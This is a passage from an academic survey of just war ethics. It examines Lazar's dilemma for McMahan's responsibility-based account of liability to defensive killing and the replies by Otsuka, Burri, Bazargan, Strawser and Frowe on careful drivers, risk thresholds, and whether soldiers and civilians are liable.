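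He then imagines that country A has attacked country B without justification. B's leaders expect to win a conventional war but lose 20,000 of their own soldiers and civilians. They could instead win with certainty, and without losing anyone, by launching massive attacks on A's economic, political and social institutions. These attacks would kill 90,000 civilians, of whom 72,000 are adults presumed liable and 18,000 are children who are not.

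Most people would say that B may not kill 90,000 civilians to save 20,000 lives. But McMahan doesn't count harms to which people are liable among an action's bad effects, so B's leaders can leave out the deaths of the 72,000 adults. They compare only 20,000 deaths on their own side with 18,000 on the other, and by that count the attack seems to prevent 2,000 more deaths than it causes.

The margin is small. B would kill the 18,000 children, whereas A's army would kill most of the 20,000. The conventional war becomes the better choice if it is even slightly worse to kill someone as a side effect than to fail to save someone from an enemy, or if more than about 3 percent of the 72,000 adults are not liable, perhaps because they opposed the war. McMahan could raise either objection, but Lazar could change the example to meet both. He notes that only eight of the 2,819 people who died in the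 September 11 attacks in the United States were children. At that rate, an attack that killed 90,000 people would kill about 255 children, and the calculation would favour it by a very wide margin.

One might object that any attack on civilians is certain to kill some people who are not liable, so soldiers should aim at other soldiers where they can. An editor of the journal that published the article made a similar point to Lazar, arguing that more soldiers than civilians are liable in any sample. Lazar doubts this is true if we leave out children, because a front-line soldier is at least as likely to be morally innocent as the average adult civilian. Even if it were true, attacking soldiers would only violate fewer rights, and the innocent soldiers who were killed would still suffer a serious wrong.

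Attacks on civilians may be even more effective when a weak group fights a powerful state. Lazar cites the political scientist Robert Pape, who studied thirteen campaigns of suicide terrorism that ended between 1980 and 2003, most of them against civilians. Pape found that in seven of them the target state made significant policy changes towards the terrorists' main political goals, whereas international military and economic coercion generally works less than a third of the time. The sample is small, and governments may have changed their policies for other reasons. But Lazar needs to show only that attacks on civilians sometimes work, because McMahan's protection for civilians depends on such attacks being almost always useless.

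If civilians are liable, their unintended deaths do not count against an attack either, so combatants on the just side could put their own safety first whenever they chose their weapons. They could bomb from a great height however many civilians died, and drop unguided bombs rather than send soldiers close enough to mark targets with lasers. Lazar thinks this permits far more killing than anyone should accept, even if armies rarely had reason to attack civilians intentionally.

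### Bin Laden's letter

McMahan ends *Killing in War* with an extract from a letter in which Osama bin Laden justified the September 11 attacks to the American people. Bin Laden wrote that American civilians were legitimate targets because they elect their governments, pay for the weapons and support the soldiers. McMahan rejects this because bin Laden had no just cause, because people must be more responsible than this to be liable to be killed, and because the attacks were not militarily effective.

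Lazar does not think the attacks were defensible either. He objects that McMahan cannot use the second ground, because McMahan needs slight responsibility to be enough to make soldiers liable. He also thinks the third is weak, because bin Laden had some reason to expect success from the record of earlier campaigns. On just cause, Lazar says only that many people would be less certain than McMahan that al-Qaeda and those it claimed to represent had no legitimate grievance. McMahan has the stronger argument on this point. On his theory, a person is liable to be killed only if killing her would help avert an objectively unjustified threat, and a legitimate grievance does not show that it would. So he can condemn the attacks without contradicting himself.

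But Lazar mainly objects to the kind of condemnation McMahan can offer. If we argue with bin Laden over his cause and his prospects, we accept that such killings would be permissible if the facts were different. Lazar believes they should be outrageous in almost any context, because "a sudden and painful death is a profoundly disproportionate response to innocent inadvertence". He also calls it dishonourable and cruel to attack such defenceless victims.

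In Lazar's view, Walzer reached plausible verdicts about war from an implausible account of how people lose the right to life, while McMahan gave a more rigorous account of that right but reached verdicts that Lazar cannot accept. Without new developments, Lazar sees little prospect of basing the ethics of war on individual rights. A theory that soldiers could apply in the chaos of battle would have to ignore most of the differences between individuals, and a plausible theory of the right to life cannot ignore them.

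The argument about McMahan doesn't fully support that. The dilemma applies to theories that base liability on a person's degree of responsibility, but someone might base liability on something soldiers can see more easily. Lazar suggests instead that we stop expecting a justified war to respect everyone's rights. Philosophers have since given a larger role to lesser-evil justifications for killing people who keep their rights, and Lazar (2016), in *Notes to War*, counts McMahan among these philosophers.

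## Why ordinary risk-takers fall under the responsibility account

In *Responsibility, Risk, and Killing in Self-Defense* (2009), Lazar had already made a more basic objection to McMahan, which the dilemma leaves aside. He argued that agent-responsibility is an inadequate basis for liability, even in an emergency between two people outside war.

If Lazar is right, McMahan cannot avoid pacifism by setting a low threshold for liability, because people who barely meet it have not done enough to lose their right to life. The test case is again McMahan's careful driver, who has done only what millions of people do every day.

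### Two arguments that may be one

Lazar distinguishes two arguments that agent-responsibility is enough to make someone liable to be killed. The Risk Argument is that whoever chooses a foreseeably risky activity should bear the harm when it goes wrong. The Responsibility Argument is based on the person's responsibility for the threat itself. He rejects the Risk Argument and claims that the Responsibility Argument reduces to it.

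The driver's case makes this claim plausible. Like McMahan's falling man, she does not mean to hurt anyone, and she has no control once the car veers. All that counts against her is her decision to drive, knowing that cars sometimes kill people, and the Risk Argument already relies on that decision. If the decision is too minor to make her liable to be killed, adding that it made her responsible for the threat does not help.

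The terrified householder who lunges at the murderer's twin has an excellent excuse for his mistake, so what counts against him is that he attacked someone knowing he could be wrong. He looks like a harder case for Lazar because he attacks on purpose, but Bazargan (2014), in *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats*, describes a similar resident, who shoots the twin at her door, as gambling with other people's lives, just like the driver.

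In *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, Peter Vallentyne holds that a person is agent-responsible for an outcome if it flows from her agency in the right way. He treats whether she owes compensation, or whether other people must share the burden, as a separate moral question.

Lazar concludes that the agent-responsibility account should not ease soldiers' consciences about killing. A soldier who wants to fight without violating rights needs a different theory of self-defence. If no better theory exists, he must either accept pacifism, which Lazar considers a real possibility, or find reasons strong enough to override his victims' rights to life.

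### Gambling with one's rights

Defenders of the responsibility account answer Vallentyne's question by appealing to fairness. Otsuka (2013), in *The Moral Responsibility Account of Liability to Defensive Killing*, asks us to imagine that you hold out your hand to a foreign dignitary at a reception. Without your knowledge, somebody projects a realistic hologram of a pistol onto your hand. The dignitary, who is used to threats on her life, draws her own gun to shoot you. Nobody could blame her, but Otsuka thinks you may kill her if you have to. Anyone who shoots at another person knows that the target might be innocent. The dignitary gambles that you are not, and she risks losing her own immunity from being killed if she is wrong.

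Otsuka compares this with Ronald Dworkin's distinction, from his work on distributive justice, between option luck and brute luck. Option luck is how a gamble turns out when the gambler should have anticipated the risk and could have declined it. Brute luck is how risks turn out when nobody took them in that way. An investor whose shares fall has bad option luck, and it is not unfair that she ends up poorer than people who left their money in the bank. Someone hit by a meteorite has bad brute luck. Otsuka thinks the dignitary and the driver are morally unlucky in much the same way as the investor is financially unlucky.

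Otsuka argues that a person who stakes everything at roulette is not in the same position as a person who sits down at a table, even though she runs a tiny risk that a meteorite is about to land on it. The roulette player could not credibly claim compensation on the ground that his bad luck was just like hers. Otsuka is replying to the objection that every action is a gamble of some kind.

That is true, but it doesn't show that the driver belongs with the roulette player. Roulette players know what they stand to lose, whereas few drivers think they are risking their right to life by driving to the cinema. Gamblers can also decline to play, but some risk-takers may have no permissible alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variation in which the innocent man at the door is the twin of a notorious child-killer, and all of a mother's evidence suggests that he will murder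 her child unless she shoots him. Parents are plausibly required to protect their children, so on her evidence she must shoot. It seems unfair for her to lose her right to life for doing what she had every reason to think was her duty.

### The pedestrian chose too

Lazar also objected in 2009 that the driver and the pedestrian are in much the same position. She could foresee that her car might go out of control, but he could foresee that someone's car might, and he still chose to walk beside the road. If both their choices helped to bring about a situation in which one of them must die, it is unclear why she should bear the whole burden, and they might as well toss a coin to decide who dies. McMahan answers that a slight difference between them remains.

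That difference is best understood as one between imposing a risk on others, as the driver does, and assuming a risk only for oneself, as the pedestrian does. Oliver (2018), in *Liability and Culpability*, argues that we must distinguish the two if we are to claim plausibly that choosing to impose risks on others can make us liable. He thinks drawing this distinction requires T. M. Scanlon's account of why choices matter.

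Lawyers face a related question when both parties to an accident were careless. *Victim Fault and Victim Strict Responsibility in Anglo-American Tort Law* gives the example of a daydreaming driver and a daydreaming pedestrian. It proposes that courts treat an unreasonable risk to others as a more serious fault than an unreasonable risk to oneself. On that view, the driver's lapse is worse even if both were equally inattentive.

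The distinction is a good answer to the claim that the two parties are exactly alike. Someone who walks beside a busy road all day may run a greater risk of being hit than any single driver runs of hitting someone, so the pedestrian could come out worse if we compared only the size of the risks they chose. But his choice endangered nobody else, which matters more. The tort proposal, however, concerns unreasonable risks, and McMahan's driver and pedestrian both behaved reasonably, so neither has a fault to weigh against the other's. The distinction therefore gives us a reason to favour the pedestrian when one of them must die, but it does not show that the driver has lost her right not to be killed.

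Bazargan thinks the driver is not liable to be killed, because death is out of proportion to so little responsibility. He holds that killing her may still be justified as a lesser evil if the person she threatens is not responsible at all. The case is different for "reckless victims", such as an adult who crosses a street he knows to be dangerous in order to buy ice cream. The driver may be slightly more responsible than he is, but Bazargan thinks this slight difference cannot outweigh the restriction on intentional killing, so a third party must not kill her to save him. McMahan thinks the same difference is enough to decide which of them should die.

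In one of his two replies to those who treat the driver and the pedestrian as morally equal, Otsuka imagines that the driver has been thrown clear and the car contains only a small child, who cannot control it. The pedestrian surely has less justification for throwing a grenade at the car in this case than when the driver was in it. Otsuka argues that the cases would not differ if the driver had not made herself liable. But they could differ even if she is not liable and keeps her right to life, because her responsibility may give us a reason to harm her rather than the child, just as it gives us a reason to harm her rather than the pedestrian.

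His other reply uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel differently about the death from anyone else, including a passenger in his cab, and we would think it strange if he did not. Otsuka points out that such regret would be out of place in the man whose rigged phone set off a bomb. This suggests that lorry drivers are responsible for accidents in a way that phone users are not. But Williams's driver may express his regret through some kind of restitution, and owing restitution falls far short of being liable to be killed.

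### What the driver could foresee

McMahan and Otsuka assume that we can tell a foreseeably risky activity from a harmless one that happens to go wrong. Burri (2020), in *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*, tests this by comparing the driver with a homeowner from Judith Thomson's example. The homeowner comes home at nine every evening and flips a light switch. One evening, through an extraordinary series of coincidences, flipping it will cause a lightning flash in a nearby house and kill his neighbour. Burri uses this example instead of McMahan's phone user because a villain rigged the phone, and the villain's role might affect our judgement.

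Defenders of the responsibility account say the driver is liable and the homeowner is not, since only the driver could foresee that she might hurt someone. Burri argues that on either of two ordinary readings of "foreseeable", the harm was foreseeable to both or to neither.

On the no-surprise view, harm is foreseeable if it would come as no surprise. Nobody should be surprised when a drunk or texting driver hits someone, and people who take such risks for small benefits are to blame. But the careful driver would rightly be astonished to learn that her trip to the cinema was about to kill a pedestrian. If she would not be astonished, she should not have driven. The homeowner would be astonished too, so neither could foresee the harm.

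On the conceivability view, harm is foreseeable if it is possible. We can always think of some way in which a careful drive, or flipping a light switch, might end in a death, so both the driver and the person who flips the switch could foresee the harm. Burri finds a similar idea in the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who think that people are responsible for whatever their voluntary actions bring about, whether or not they are at fault. But Honoré adds that if the conduct was not socially undesirable, an apology will often be enough, so responsibility of that kind can hardly make someone liable to be killed.

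Tort lawyers have had the same trouble with foreseeability. Owen (2009) reports the complaint that the law needs firmer concepts. He cites a 1993 Alabama case against a Pepsi bottling company in which two judges dissented, in part because they thought there was evidence that the risk was foreseeable. He also considers the idea that even unforeseeable consequences are in a way foreseeable, since we all know that unexpected things sometimes happen.

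Either reading would leave McMahan facing one half of Lazar's dilemma. If only unsurprising harm counts, a soldier who would be astonished to learn that his cause is unjust escapes liability, and so do many of his comrades. If any conceivable harm counts, a mathematics teacher whose pupil becomes a gunner is responsible for what the gunner does. McMahan's own test is very easy to meet, so it is closer to the second reading.

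### A cut-off for risk

The obvious remedy is a probability threshold, and Bazargan gives a reason for having one. Someone who knowingly imposes a non-negligible risk shows that she is willing to risk violating other people's rights for her own ends. Imposing a negligible risk doesn't show this, because everything we do carries some negligible risk. Perhaps the driver is above the threshold and the homeowner is below it.

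Suppose an activity is foreseeably risky if an hour of it has more than a one-in-a-million chance of seriously harming an innocent person, a figure Burri uses for illustration. Suppose also that an hour of careful driving has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing a pedestrian, and that flipping a light switch has a one-in-ten-trillion chance of killing someone. These last two figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. If each occasion carries an independent chance *p* of a death, the chance of at least one death in *n* occasions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

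| What we count | Occasions | Chance of at least one death |
|---|---|---|
| One hour of careful driving | 1 | 1 in 10 million |
| One driver's lifetime on the road | 15,000 | about 1 in 670 |
| A whole country's driving in a day | 50 million | about 99 percent |
| One flip of a light switch | 1 | 1 in 10 trillion |
| One person's lifetime of flips | 250,000 | about 1 in 40 million |
| Everyone's flips in a year | 30 trillion | about 95 percent |

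The careful driver's risk of killing someone is a tenth of Burri's threshold, so she escapes liability along with the homeowner. Yet we should expect careful drivers in that country to kill about five pedestrians a day. We could lower the threshold until it included her, or count a lifetime of driving as the activity, which would put her risk far above one in a million. McMahan would need a reason for either choice that did not just assume that drivers are liable. Pointing out that deaths from driving are practically certain does not help either, because on these figures deaths from light switches are too.

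Also, no individual driver makes it nearly certain that someone will die. A transport minister who decides whether to allow driving can predict that people will die as a result, but each motorist adds only one chance in ten million an hour. McMahan's account makes the motorist liable, and only in the rare case where her own risk comes true.

War is different because, when a state starts an unjust war, the risk its taxpayers and voters took by supporting it comes true for all of them at once.

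Burri has two objections to any numerical threshold. The first is that people would seldom know which side of it they were on. When an experienced owner takes a gentle dog for a walk, the risk depends on the breed, the route and whether the dog stays on its lead, and nobody has data that detailed. On McMahan's account, people choose to do something risky, which makes little sense if they cannot tell that it is risky.

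Her other objection is that there may be no correct figure to know. We naturally measure a risk by counting how often the harm happens among similar cases, but every case belongs to many groups. The rate for experienced owners with gentle dogs in 2018 may differ from the rate for the decade before, and neither group is the right one to use. We could ask whether the risk is above the threshold in enough of several plausible groups. That would ease this problem, but it would make it even harder for the dog's owner to know whether her risk is above the threshold.

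The driver's risk also depends on how we describe it. Bazargan notes that the chance of killing someone by driving is not negligible, but there is a negligible chance that a safe driver in a well-kept car will kill a child in a front garden because of a mechanical failure. He thinks this description is too specific because it leaves out the other ways safe drivers can hurt people. That seems reasonable, but he sets aside the general question of how to choose a description, and a risk threshold is of little use until someone answers it.

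### Duties of care

Burri thinks there is a better way to distinguish the driver from the homeowner. She calls an activity foreseeably risky if we may engage in it only while observing fairly well-defined duties of care. We have learned that driving is dangerous, and we allow it because it is valuable and drivers can reduce the danger by training, slowing down in bad weather and staying sober. Those duties are a warning that some danger remains, and people have no such duties when switching on a light.

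She adds two refinements. First, the danger must be one that a reasonable person could know about. If talking to people while you had bad breath could give them lung cancer, and nobody had discovered this, you would not be responsible for the cancers. Second, the harm must come from a danger that the duties exist to prevent. Suppose you drive past a house at a moderate speed and the noise of your engine gives a heart attack to a patient resting on the porch. Driving is risky, but the duties of drivers have nothing to do with startling people on porches, so you are no more responsible than the homeowner.

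This improves on a numerical threshold, since people generally know what care an activity requires of them. It would also shorten the list of civilians whom Lazar thinks a low bar makes liable. The mathematics teacher has duties of care towards her pupils, but none is meant to stop them becoming gunners. The gunsmith would not be excluded as easily, because some of the care we expect of gun dealers is meant to keep guns away from people who will misuse them.

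It does not separate soldiers from civilians, though. A cook on an aircraft carrier has to take care not to poison the crew, but that duty does not concern unjust wars. McMahan could answer that joining the armed forces is itself risky, and that anyone who joins must first make sure he will not be fighting for a bad cause. But it would be hard to deny that a munitions worker or a voter has a similar duty, so some civilians would still be as responsible as the cook.

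### Paying for one's choices

Even if the driver is responsible in a way that the homeowner is not, it may not be fair for her to lose her life. Otsuka's appeal to option luck belongs to luck egalitarianism, the view that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others because of sheer bad luck, but not because of their own choices. Burri argues that this view can support the driver's liability only in a society that is already just.

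Luck egalitarians hold people responsible for their choices on the assumption that everyone had equally valuable options. Burri imagines that the driver has a disability that makes walking painful. She dislikes the risks of driving and drives only because her life would be much worse if she stayed at home. The pedestrian is healthy, loves walking and cycling, and has never needed to drive. It seems unfair to hold the driver responsible for a gamble she would gladly have avoided if she had had a safe alternative as good as his.

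Now suppose that everyone has the same abilities, tastes and options, and sometimes drives to the cinema when they could have taken the underground. One evening a car veers towards a pedestrian, who says that it is fairer for the driver to die because she chose to drive. But he makes the same choice on other evenings, and the only difference is that her drive went wrong. If that were enough to make her liable, the homeowner would be liable too, since flipping the switch went wrong for him. Burri compares two investors who did the same research and bought different shares, one of which rose while the other fell. There may be good reasons to let them keep their gains and losses, such as efficiency, but their choices do not make this outcome fairer than the reverse.

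McMahan might reply that he needs only a small difference between the driver and the pedestrian, and that the pedestrian did not create this threat, whatever he does on other evenings. But if creating the threat were enough to make the driver liable, the homeowner would be liable too. McMahan therefore has to appeal to the driver's choice of a risky activity, and in Burri's imagined society the pedestrian makes that choice as often as she does.

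Even in a society where people differ, we can choose who bears the costs of accidents. Drivers might have to bear them all, or the costs of accidents that happen despite careful driving might fall on whoever suffers them. Luck egalitarians have no reason to prefer either rule if everyone has fair options and knows the rule in advance. They think people should live with the consequences of their choices, but this does not settle which consequences a choice should have. One might object that leaving the costs with pedestrians would permit drivers to harm them without their consent. Burri replies that drivers would be permitted only to drive with care, and the question is who should bear the harm when that goes wrong.

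Other considerations might decide between the rules. Economists argue that if people bear the full costs of their activities, they will drive about as much as is best for everyone. But Burri, citing Lazar, notes that general welfare could suffer if people began to arm themselves against the dangers of other people's everyday activities. Whichever consideration prevailed would then decide the question that defenders of the responsibility account settle by appeal to the driver's choice.

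Burri concludes that holding people responsible for their choices supports the liability of careful risk-takers only if five conditions hold:

1. People have substantively equal opportunities.
2. They can reasonably avoid the risky activity.
3. Everyone knows that those who engage in it must absorb any unjustified harm that they threaten.
4. There are independent moral reasons for making them absorb it.
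5. People differ enough in how they live that they are not simply imposing the same risks on each other.

In practice, these conditions are rarely met together for driving or other permissible risky activities. They seem even less likely to be met for soldiers. A recruit who enlists because there is no other work where he lives, in a country that teaches him that its soldiers may fight in any war, has neither a reasonable alternative nor fair warning of what he stands to lose.

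Burri also doubts that liability should depend on such conditions at all. If someone attacks you without any excuse, you may defend yourself without knowing whether he had equal opportunities. A culpable attacker could always have refrained, and he had reason to know that he should, so he cannot reasonably complain if he bears the harm. She thinks this is a reason to base liability on culpability, which would leave the careful driver's right to life intact.

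## Replies that keep the bar for liability low

Basing liability on culpability would also mean that enemy soldiers who fight in good faith are not liable to be killed. Several philosophers keep the bar low to avoid that result, and try to show that this makes fewer civilians liable than Lazar thinks. McMahan (2011), in *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War*, argues that most soldiers on the unjust side are responsible enough to be liable and most civilians are not. Others accept that more civilians are liable, or hold that slightly responsible people are liable to some harm but not to death.

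### How much danger each person adds

McMahan lists six things on which a person's liability depends:

1. The expected wrongful harm that will occur unless someone harms her, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability.
2. How much she contributes causally to that harm.
3. Whether the harm is foreseeable, and whether she contributes intentionally, recklessly or negligently.
4. How far any excuse reduces her responsibility.
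5. Whether other people are more responsible, and by how much.
6. How much harming her would reduce the expected harm.

Lazar pointed out that many soldiers never hurt anyone. McMahan answers that almost all soldiers in combat roles go armed into a war zone and would kill combatants on the just side rather than let themselves or their comrades die. A soldier who never has to do this has been lucky, but he has still made it significantly more likely that innocent people will die, and for McMahan that is enough to make him liable. Civilians add far less danger. McMahan compares them to ordinary motorists, including reckless ones, and compares soldiers to a driver in your area who intends to run you over if he finds you.

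This is a good answer to the case of riflemen who hold their fire, unless they would do so even when the enemy was about to kill them. Marshall's figures are too weak to show that many soldiers are like that. The aircraft carrier's crew is a harder case. McMahan notes that the planes could not fly, or get within range of their targets, without the support staff. But that is true of the staff as a group, and the ship would sail without any one cook. He considers civilians one at a time, and finds that a single vote or tax payment changes nothing. The cook would not be liable by that test, and the planes could not fly without taxpayers as a group either.

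His better point about the crew is that most soldiers in support roles have combat training and will fight if they have to, so the cook adds a risk that the taxpayer does not. That risk depends on the war, since a cook on a ship that no enemy can reach is unlikely to pick up a weapon.

McMahan also considers the civilian contributions on Lazar's list. People vote for many reasons, often when no war is in prospect. Taxes are compulsory and mostly fund worthwhile things, so paying them is justified, and he thinks a justified act cannot make anyone liable. Workers strengthen their state's economy, but so do foreigners who trade with it or lend it money, and if that were enough for liability, those foreigners would be liable too. Failing to protest does not cause anything, and protesting against every wrong one's state commits would be "more than a full-time job".

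These are convincing replies about ordinary taxpayers, but not about munitions workers, so they reduce the overlap between soldiers and civilians without removing it.

McMahan also thinks that soldiers have weaker excuses than civilians. A civilian knows that nothing she does will have much effect, so she has less reason than a soldier to find out whether the war is just. But McMahan's *Duty, Obedience, Desert, and Proportionality in War* (2011) argues that in virtually every war, most of those who fought unjustly believed their cause was just, because people are disposed to trust their own leaders. He needs this claim to answer critics who fear that soldiers would refuse to fight just wars if they had to judge for themselves. It also supports Lazar's claim that many unjust combatants have good excuses. If most unjust combatants are honestly mistaken, the case for fighting them depends heavily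 on the bar for liability being low.

### Acting on a presumption

Some unjust combatants will not meet even a low bar for liability, and their enemies cannot tell which ones. McMahan supposes that about 95 percent of the unjust combatants in some war are liable and that just combatants reasonably believe this. A just combatant may then be permitted, in the evidence-relative sense, to kill an enemy about whom he knows nothing else. The philosopher Derek Parfit uses this term for acts that would be permissible if things were as the evidence suggests. An act is permissible in the fact-relative sense if it is permissible given how things really are.

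*Killing in War* implied that a just combatant who attacked a harmless enemy by a reasonable mistake would be threatening someone who was not liable, and so might become liable himself. McMahan now rejects this. He imagines a practical joker who pretends so convincingly that he is about to murder someone that his armed victim is about to shoot him. A bystander who knows the truth, and could save the joker only by killing the victim, must not do so, because the joker is more responsible for the fact that one of them will die. Harmless unjust combatants are also responsible for seeming dangerous, since they have chosen to be in a war zone in the uniform of people who kill. Lazar had objected that McMahan never defended this ground of liability, and this argument is McMahan's defence of it. But the joker is a poor model for a conscript whose government would have executed him for staying at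 home.

McMahan also gives a fuller defence of the idea that non-liable soldiers die as a side effect. Suppose a pilot in a just war sees 99 enemy soldiers and one civilian in a field, and his only weapon is a bomb that will kill them all. Most people agree that he can drop it without intending the civilian's death. This does not seem to change if the soldiers put a uniform on the civilian so that the pilot can't pick him out. Now suppose that a helicopter crew instead shoots all 100 people one by one. McMahan concedes that the crew member who aims at the civilian intends to kill him. But he thinks this does not violate the constraint against intentionally killing the innocent, because the crew member reasonably mistakes the civilian for a soldier and does not need him to be there to kill the others.

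He adds that the same could be true if the numbers were reversed, with 99 disguised civilians and one soldier. This is much harder to accept, because the crew would know that each person they aimed at was almost certainly a civilian, and could not reasonably mistake him for a soldier. If they may shoot anyway, the constraint gives civilians little protection when a fighter hides among them, and the civilians have to rely on proportionality instead. McMahan's argument would then avoid pacifism but also permit a great deal of deliberate shooting at civilians.

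His argument is more plausible when most targets are liable. If just combatants kill 10,000 enemy soldiers and 95 percent are liable, 500 of the dead are not. Benbaji (2018), in *The Lesser Evil Dilemma for Sparing Civilians*, illustrates Lazar's later work with a 50 percent chance that a soldier is liable and a 25 percent chance that a civilian is. At the 50 percent rate, 5,000 of the 10,000 soldiers would not be liable. Neither the 95 percent nor the 50 percent figure comes from a survey of soldiers, which would be hard to conduct.

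The Overlap Hypothesis can hold even if a high share of soldiers are liable, because a small share of a large civilian population is still a lot of people. Suppose an unjust state has 500,000 soldiers and 40 million adult civilians, and 95 percent of the soldiers but only 5 percent of the civilians are liable. Then 475,000 soldiers and 2 million civilians are liable. A presumption based on these rates would protect a civilian the enemy knows nothing about, but not one it knows is building missiles.

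Strawser, in *Walking the Tightrope of Just War*, from the same 2011 symposium as McMahan's article, objects that Lazar demands too much knowledge. If a stranger runs at you in the street with a large knife, you do not know his personal history, his beliefs or why he decided to attack. Most people think you may defend yourself anyway, because nothing suggests that he is justified or not responsible for his actions. Strawser argues that the only other thing a soldier needs to know is that his own cause is just, as a Polish soldier could know when Germany invaded. There is usually more doubt in war, but he thinks the difference is only one of degree, so anyone who forbids killing in war because of that doubt must also forbid much ordinary self-defence. He rejects Lazar's paradox about indiscriminate killing on the same ground, since the paradox treats a difficult distinction as an impossible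 one.

This shows that soldiers do not need certainty. But the knife is good evidence about the stranger partly because few people who charge at others with knives have an excuse. A far larger share of enemy conscripts have one, and an artillery crew cannot see whether its targets are armed. These are differences of degree, but they can matter if they are large enough.

Strawser protects civilians by appealing to how little anyone can know about them. He argues that most are essentially not responsible for the war, because their contributions are indirect and they can foresee that these will be negligible. Soldiers would also have to know that killing a civilian would thwart her contribution and that a lesser measure, such as capturing her, would not work as well. He allows that a few civilians, mostly high-level decision-makers, might still be legitimate targets, and does not find this implausible.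 But Lazar's argument is about a much larger group. It includes arms factory workers, who have little reason to think that they contribute nothing, and attackers often know where their factories are.

Strawser also suggests changing McMahan's theory so that a person who acts permissibly on her evidence can never become liable. This would protect just combatants who killed by reasonable mistake, but also the careful driver and unjust combatants whose governments had deceived them. Just combatants would have to find out what evidence their enemies had and spare those who had good reason to believe in their cause. Strawser thinks they could often do this by judging whole groups. With this change, however, he gives up the low bar for liability, and he accepts that it is unjust to go to war where nobody can win by fighting justly.

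He proposes replacing the division between combatants and civilians with several grades, each based on how liable its members reasonably appear to be and each with its own rules of engagement. An army could then treat a military lawyer who tries to restrain her unjust comrades differently from a fighter. As a precedent he cites the war in Afghanistan, where NATO forces used lethal strikes against al-Qaeda more readily than against the Taliban, though for pragmatic reasons. Grades would lead to fewer serious mistakes, but soldiers would still have to work out which grade an enemy belonged to, and someone dropping a bomb on a mixed unit cannot treat each member differently.

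### Whether contributions have sizes

McMahan's defence of civilians relies on the idea that some contributions to a threat are larger than others. Cécile Fabre also thinks a contribution must be significant to make anyone liable. Frowe disagrees and argues that it matters whether a person contributes, but not how much.

A person's contribution to a death is hard to measure. Bazargan imagines twenty people who push a boulder off a cliff onto an innocent person, although fewer people could have done it. If we measure each pusher's contribution by the difference it made, nobody contributed anything, because the boulder would have fallen without him. If we measure it by force, each contributed a twentieth, but that does not show that he was only a twentieth of a cause of the death. We could also ask how much each push raised the probability of the death, but the answer depends on what we assume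 the others would have done. These measures can rank the same people differently, and it is not obvious that any of them is right.

Frowe notes that Victor Tadros and Carolina Sartorio have cast doubt on whether causal contributions differ in size, while Helen Beebee and Alex Kaiserman partly defend a role for degrees of causation in liability. If the sceptics are right, McMahan cannot argue that taxpayers escape liability because their contributions are small. He could appeal instead to how much risk each person adds and how much harm killing her would avert, since we can compare those without deciding how much of a cause she is. But if the navy could easily replace the carrier's cook, killing him would avert hardly any more harm than killing a taxpayer. The cook would then be liable, if at all, mainly because he might one day have to fight.

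Frowe reports that Tadros and Kimberly Ferzan think a person can be liable without contributing to the threat, if she is culpable in some relevant way. That could make an enthusiastic supporter of an unjust war liable even if her support made no difference.

Frowe's view avoids the double standard that Lazar sees in McMahan's, because it does not excuse civilians for contributing less than soldiers do. She accepts much of what Lazar considers unacceptable, and counts herself and Tadros among those who argue that killing civilians in war is not generally worse than killing soldiers. On her view, armies still may not kill civilians whenever they like, because soldiers can seldom stop a war by killing one voter. But for civilians who contribute, this protection depends on whether killing them would work, and Lazar thinks that kind of protection is too weak.

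### Killing civilians to end a war

McMahan agrees with Lazar that, in principle, even a minimally responsible civilian can be liable if killing her is the way to save someone who is not responsible at all. He does not find this counterintuitive when the killing is defensive, for example when it stops her from making a small contribution without which an innocent person would not die. But killing a single civilian almost never works that way. If it works at all, it is usually by frightening other people into giving up.

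In opportunistic killing, the killer uses the victim's death to gain something he could not have gained if the victim had been absent. Eliminative killing only removes a threat or an obstacle. McMahan suggests that opportunistic killing is harder to justify, and that people may be liable to it only if significantly culpable. That would protect barely responsible civilians from terrorism while leaving barely responsible soldiers liable to defensive attack.

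The distinction is intuitive, but it does not cover all of Lazar's examples. A blockade or an attack on factories may stop an army by cutting off its supplies, which does not require terrifying anyone. Cheyney Ryan, a pacifist critic of just war theory, doubts that even attacks meant to change civilians' minds are always opportunistic. Frowe reports his analogy with Mafia bosses who have ordered a violent turf war. If harming the bosses would persuade them to end it, few people would object that we were using them. Ryan thinks citizens who knowingly sustain a war are in a similar position. The analogy works best for people who could stop the war. Most civilians cannot, and a terrorist bombing kills some of them to persuade others.

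McMahan therefore considers a case in which the only way to prevent further deaths on the just side is to cut off the army's money and supplies by killing everyone who contributes to the war, however slightly. As with the prison guards, he answers that numbers matter to narrow proportionality when each person is only slightly responsible, because killing any one person does less good when more people share in producing the threat.

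That explanation does not work if every threat is separate. Suppose 1,000 people are queuing outside your door and each will kill you unless you kill him. Many philosophers think you may kill them all if they are fully culpable. But if they are all innocent like the careful driver, it seems wrong to kill them all to save yourself, although you may kill any one of them if he comes alone.

David Rodin's explanation is that harms to liable people still count as bad, though at a discount, so with enough people the total outweighs the justification for killing them. McMahan objects that this would also limit the number of villains you may kill. He instead starts from how two people should share a harm that one or both must suffer. If you are 90 percent responsible for it and I am 10 percent responsible, then ideally you should suffer 90 percent of it. When the harm cannot be divided, you are liable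 to all of it, but you then suffer more than your fair share, and I may owe you compensation. Each innocent threatener you kill likewise suffers slightly more than his share, and these excesses add up.

Suppose each threatener's fair share of the harm is also 90 percent and yours is 10. If you die, you suffer 90 percentage points more than your share, and each threatener you kill suffers 10 points more than his. If these excesses simply add up, nine such deaths are as unjust as yours, so you may not kill ten people to save yourself. The figures are only illustrative, but they show the limit on how many you may kill could be quite low.

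McMahan first wrote that killing culpable threateners leaves no such injustice, and then corrected himself. Even someone facing a murderer should accept a small injury if it lets her stop him without killing him, so each murderer killed in self-defence has suffered a little too much. He suggests that these excesses may be too small to outweigh a life, however many there are, just as perhaps no number of momentary mild pains, each felt by a different person, is worse than one death. He admits that the whole explanation is speculative.

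Bazargan makes a stronger objection. On McMahan's account, killing a liable person does not wrong him, even if he is liable only because of bad luck, so there is no injustice to add up. Bazargan writes that such a person might have a complaint "against the gods, but not against us". McMahan could reply that a harm to which someone is liable can still be unfair, but that would make his distinction between liability and lesser-evil justification less clear.

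### Liable to something less than death

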